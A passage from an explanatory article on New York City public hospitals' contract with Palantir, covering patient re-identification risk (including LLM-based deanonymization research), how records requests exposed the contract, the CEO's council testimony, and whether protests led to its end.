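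HIPAA's method would have removed some of the details she used. In a later study of hospital data, Sweeney and colleagues matched 28 per cent of newspaper cases in Maine and 34 per cent in Vermont. After they redacted the records to HIPAA's standard, they matched about 3 and 11 per cent. The campaigners' claim that re-identification is often trivial is therefore too strong for records that meet the standard, at least when the matching relies on news stories. Still, if an attacker had an equally useful story about every patient in a system that treats a million a year, even 3 per cent would be a lot of people. Most patients never appear in the news, but their employers and relatives may know just as much about them.

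AI has made the search much easier. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen and colleagues used language models to match anonymous online accounts to the people behind them or to other accounts held by the same people. At best, they found 68 per cent of the true matches, and 90 per cent of the matches they proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none. The percentages do not carry over to hospital records, because the study covered internet users rather than patients. But the method works on ordinary prose, and clinical notes contain a lot of it. A note might mention that a patient drives a school bus and has twins, and a model can search for that combination without anyone first putting the details into a table.

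Language models can also help to remove such details before a hospital shares the notes. However, the hospital has to catch every revealing phrase, because one or two that it missed may be enough to identify the patient. The safest course is to leave the notes out of any de-identified dataset unless its users need them.

### How the contract became public

Researchers at the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker peace and justice organisation, obtained the contract documents through a public records request. On 11 February 2026 the group published an online map of institutions, investors and politicians with ties to Palantir, which it announced in *New map reveals Palantir ties with health systems and universities* (2026). It also shared the documents with The Intercept, which reported on the payments four days later.

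Palantir was already controversial in New York. Bloomberg Government's *New York Pension Funds Scrutinize Palantir Over ICE Contract* (2026) reported on 5 February that the city and state pension funds, which held about $900 million of the company's shares, were questioning it about its work for immigration agencies. The hospital contract gave local campaigners a more local issue, because the city's own public hospitals were paying Palantir to handle patients' records.

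New York Communities for Change, NYC Planet Over Profit, the Climate Organizing Hub and the immigrant rights group Make the Road demanded an end to the contract. Residents testified against it before the council's hospitals committee. Jonathan Westin of the Climate Organizing Hub wanted the hospitals to "immediately sever" the contract.

### What Katz told the council

Katz spoke to the council on 16 March. According to The Intercept's *Palantir Will No Longer Profit Off of New Yorkers’ Health Data* (2026), he said there was an "absolute firewall" between patients' data and Palantir's government customers, including ICE. He said the hospitals had had no problems and were ending the contract because "we always intended it to be a short-term solution". The hospitals would take over the data analysis themselves.

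"Firewall" could mean the contract's ban on sharing data with ICE, a technical barrier between computer systems, or both. Katz's assurance is plausible, and no public evidence contradicts it, but the hospitals do not seem to have published an audit. NPR reported in July that ICE itself had passed Medicaid records to Palantir, and no barrier around the hospitals' data could affect those records.

### Whether protest ended the contract

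Campaigners claim credit for the hospitals' decision. The joint factsheet says the hospitals dropped Palantir "following organizer pressure", and the Maine AFL-CIO, a union federation, says the Purge Palantir campaign "successfully pushed" them to do it. American Friends Service Committee's *NYC Hospital CEO announces Palantir contract will not be renewed* (2026) makes the more cautious claim that Katz's statement followed The Intercept's report and local action.

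The timing partly supports the campaigners. Katz announced the decision a month after the contract became public, speaking to a council that had heard residents object to it. There seems to be no earlier public statement that the hospitals planned to stop using Palantir. Katz also had a reason to play down the protests, since saying he had given way to one campaign might have encouraged others.

But the protests did not set the contract's end date. By 17 February, two days after its first report, The Intercept had added Shrier's statement that the contract was due to expire in the autumn. Westin had demanded immediate cancellation, but the hospitals kept Palantir on after Katz's testimony. This is consistent with a contract that was always meant to be temporary, but also with a hospital system that had planned to renew and then decided that letting the contract expire was the easiest way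 to end it.

City politics may have mattered too. Zohran Mamdani, a democratic socialist whom Palantir's Alex Karp had often criticised, had recently become mayor. The mayor influences the hospital system through appointments to its board, and Mamdani had renominated Katz as the system's president late in 2025. There is no public evidence that Mamdani intervened, but even if he didn't, Katz would have had good reason to expect trouble over a renewal.

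The protests probably made renewal less likely and led Katz to announce the decision earlier, but it is much less clear that the hospitals would have renewed without them. Internal records could settle this. If managers were budgeting for an in-house replacement in 2025, the campaign mostly coincided with a decision they had already made. The campaigners deserve most of the credit if managers were still preparing to renew in January 2026.

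It is clearer that the campaigners exposed the contract. Without the records request, the contract might have expired or continued with hardly anyone outside the hospitals noticing. Campaigners have also used the decision elsewhere. The Change.org petition *Mount Sinai* asks the private hospital system of that name to follow the public hospitals' example.

### After October 2026

Neither the hospitals nor Palantir seems to have publicly confirmed that the contract ended in October. Katz's testimony and Shrier's statement make that likely, but by early December there was no public sign of a final payment, a closing date or a short extension to finish the handover.

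The replacement is also unclear. Katz said the work would move in-house, which could mean that the hospitals' staff would write new software or that they would do the analysis with another supplier's tools. Either way, software may still scan patients' notes, so people who object to the scanning itself would need to know what the new system can read.

This tool should have been much easier to replace than the NHS platform, because no operating theatre or ward depended on it. If its replacement was late, the hospitals would have missed some charges or delayed claims. Insurers set deadlines for claims, so a long delay could have permanently cost the hospitals some of that money.

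The hospitals do not appear to have announced what happened to the data. HIPAA requires contracts like this one to make the contractor return or destroy identifiable records when the work ends or, if neither is feasible, keep protecting them. That rule does not cover de-identified records, so Palantir may be able to keep any it made with the hospitals' permission, unless the contract requires otherwise.

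New Yorkers could file another public records request for proof that Palantir deleted the identifiable records, and for any permission the hospitals gave the company to de-identify patients' data. If the hospitals never gave permission, they could say so publicly without revealing anything about a patient.
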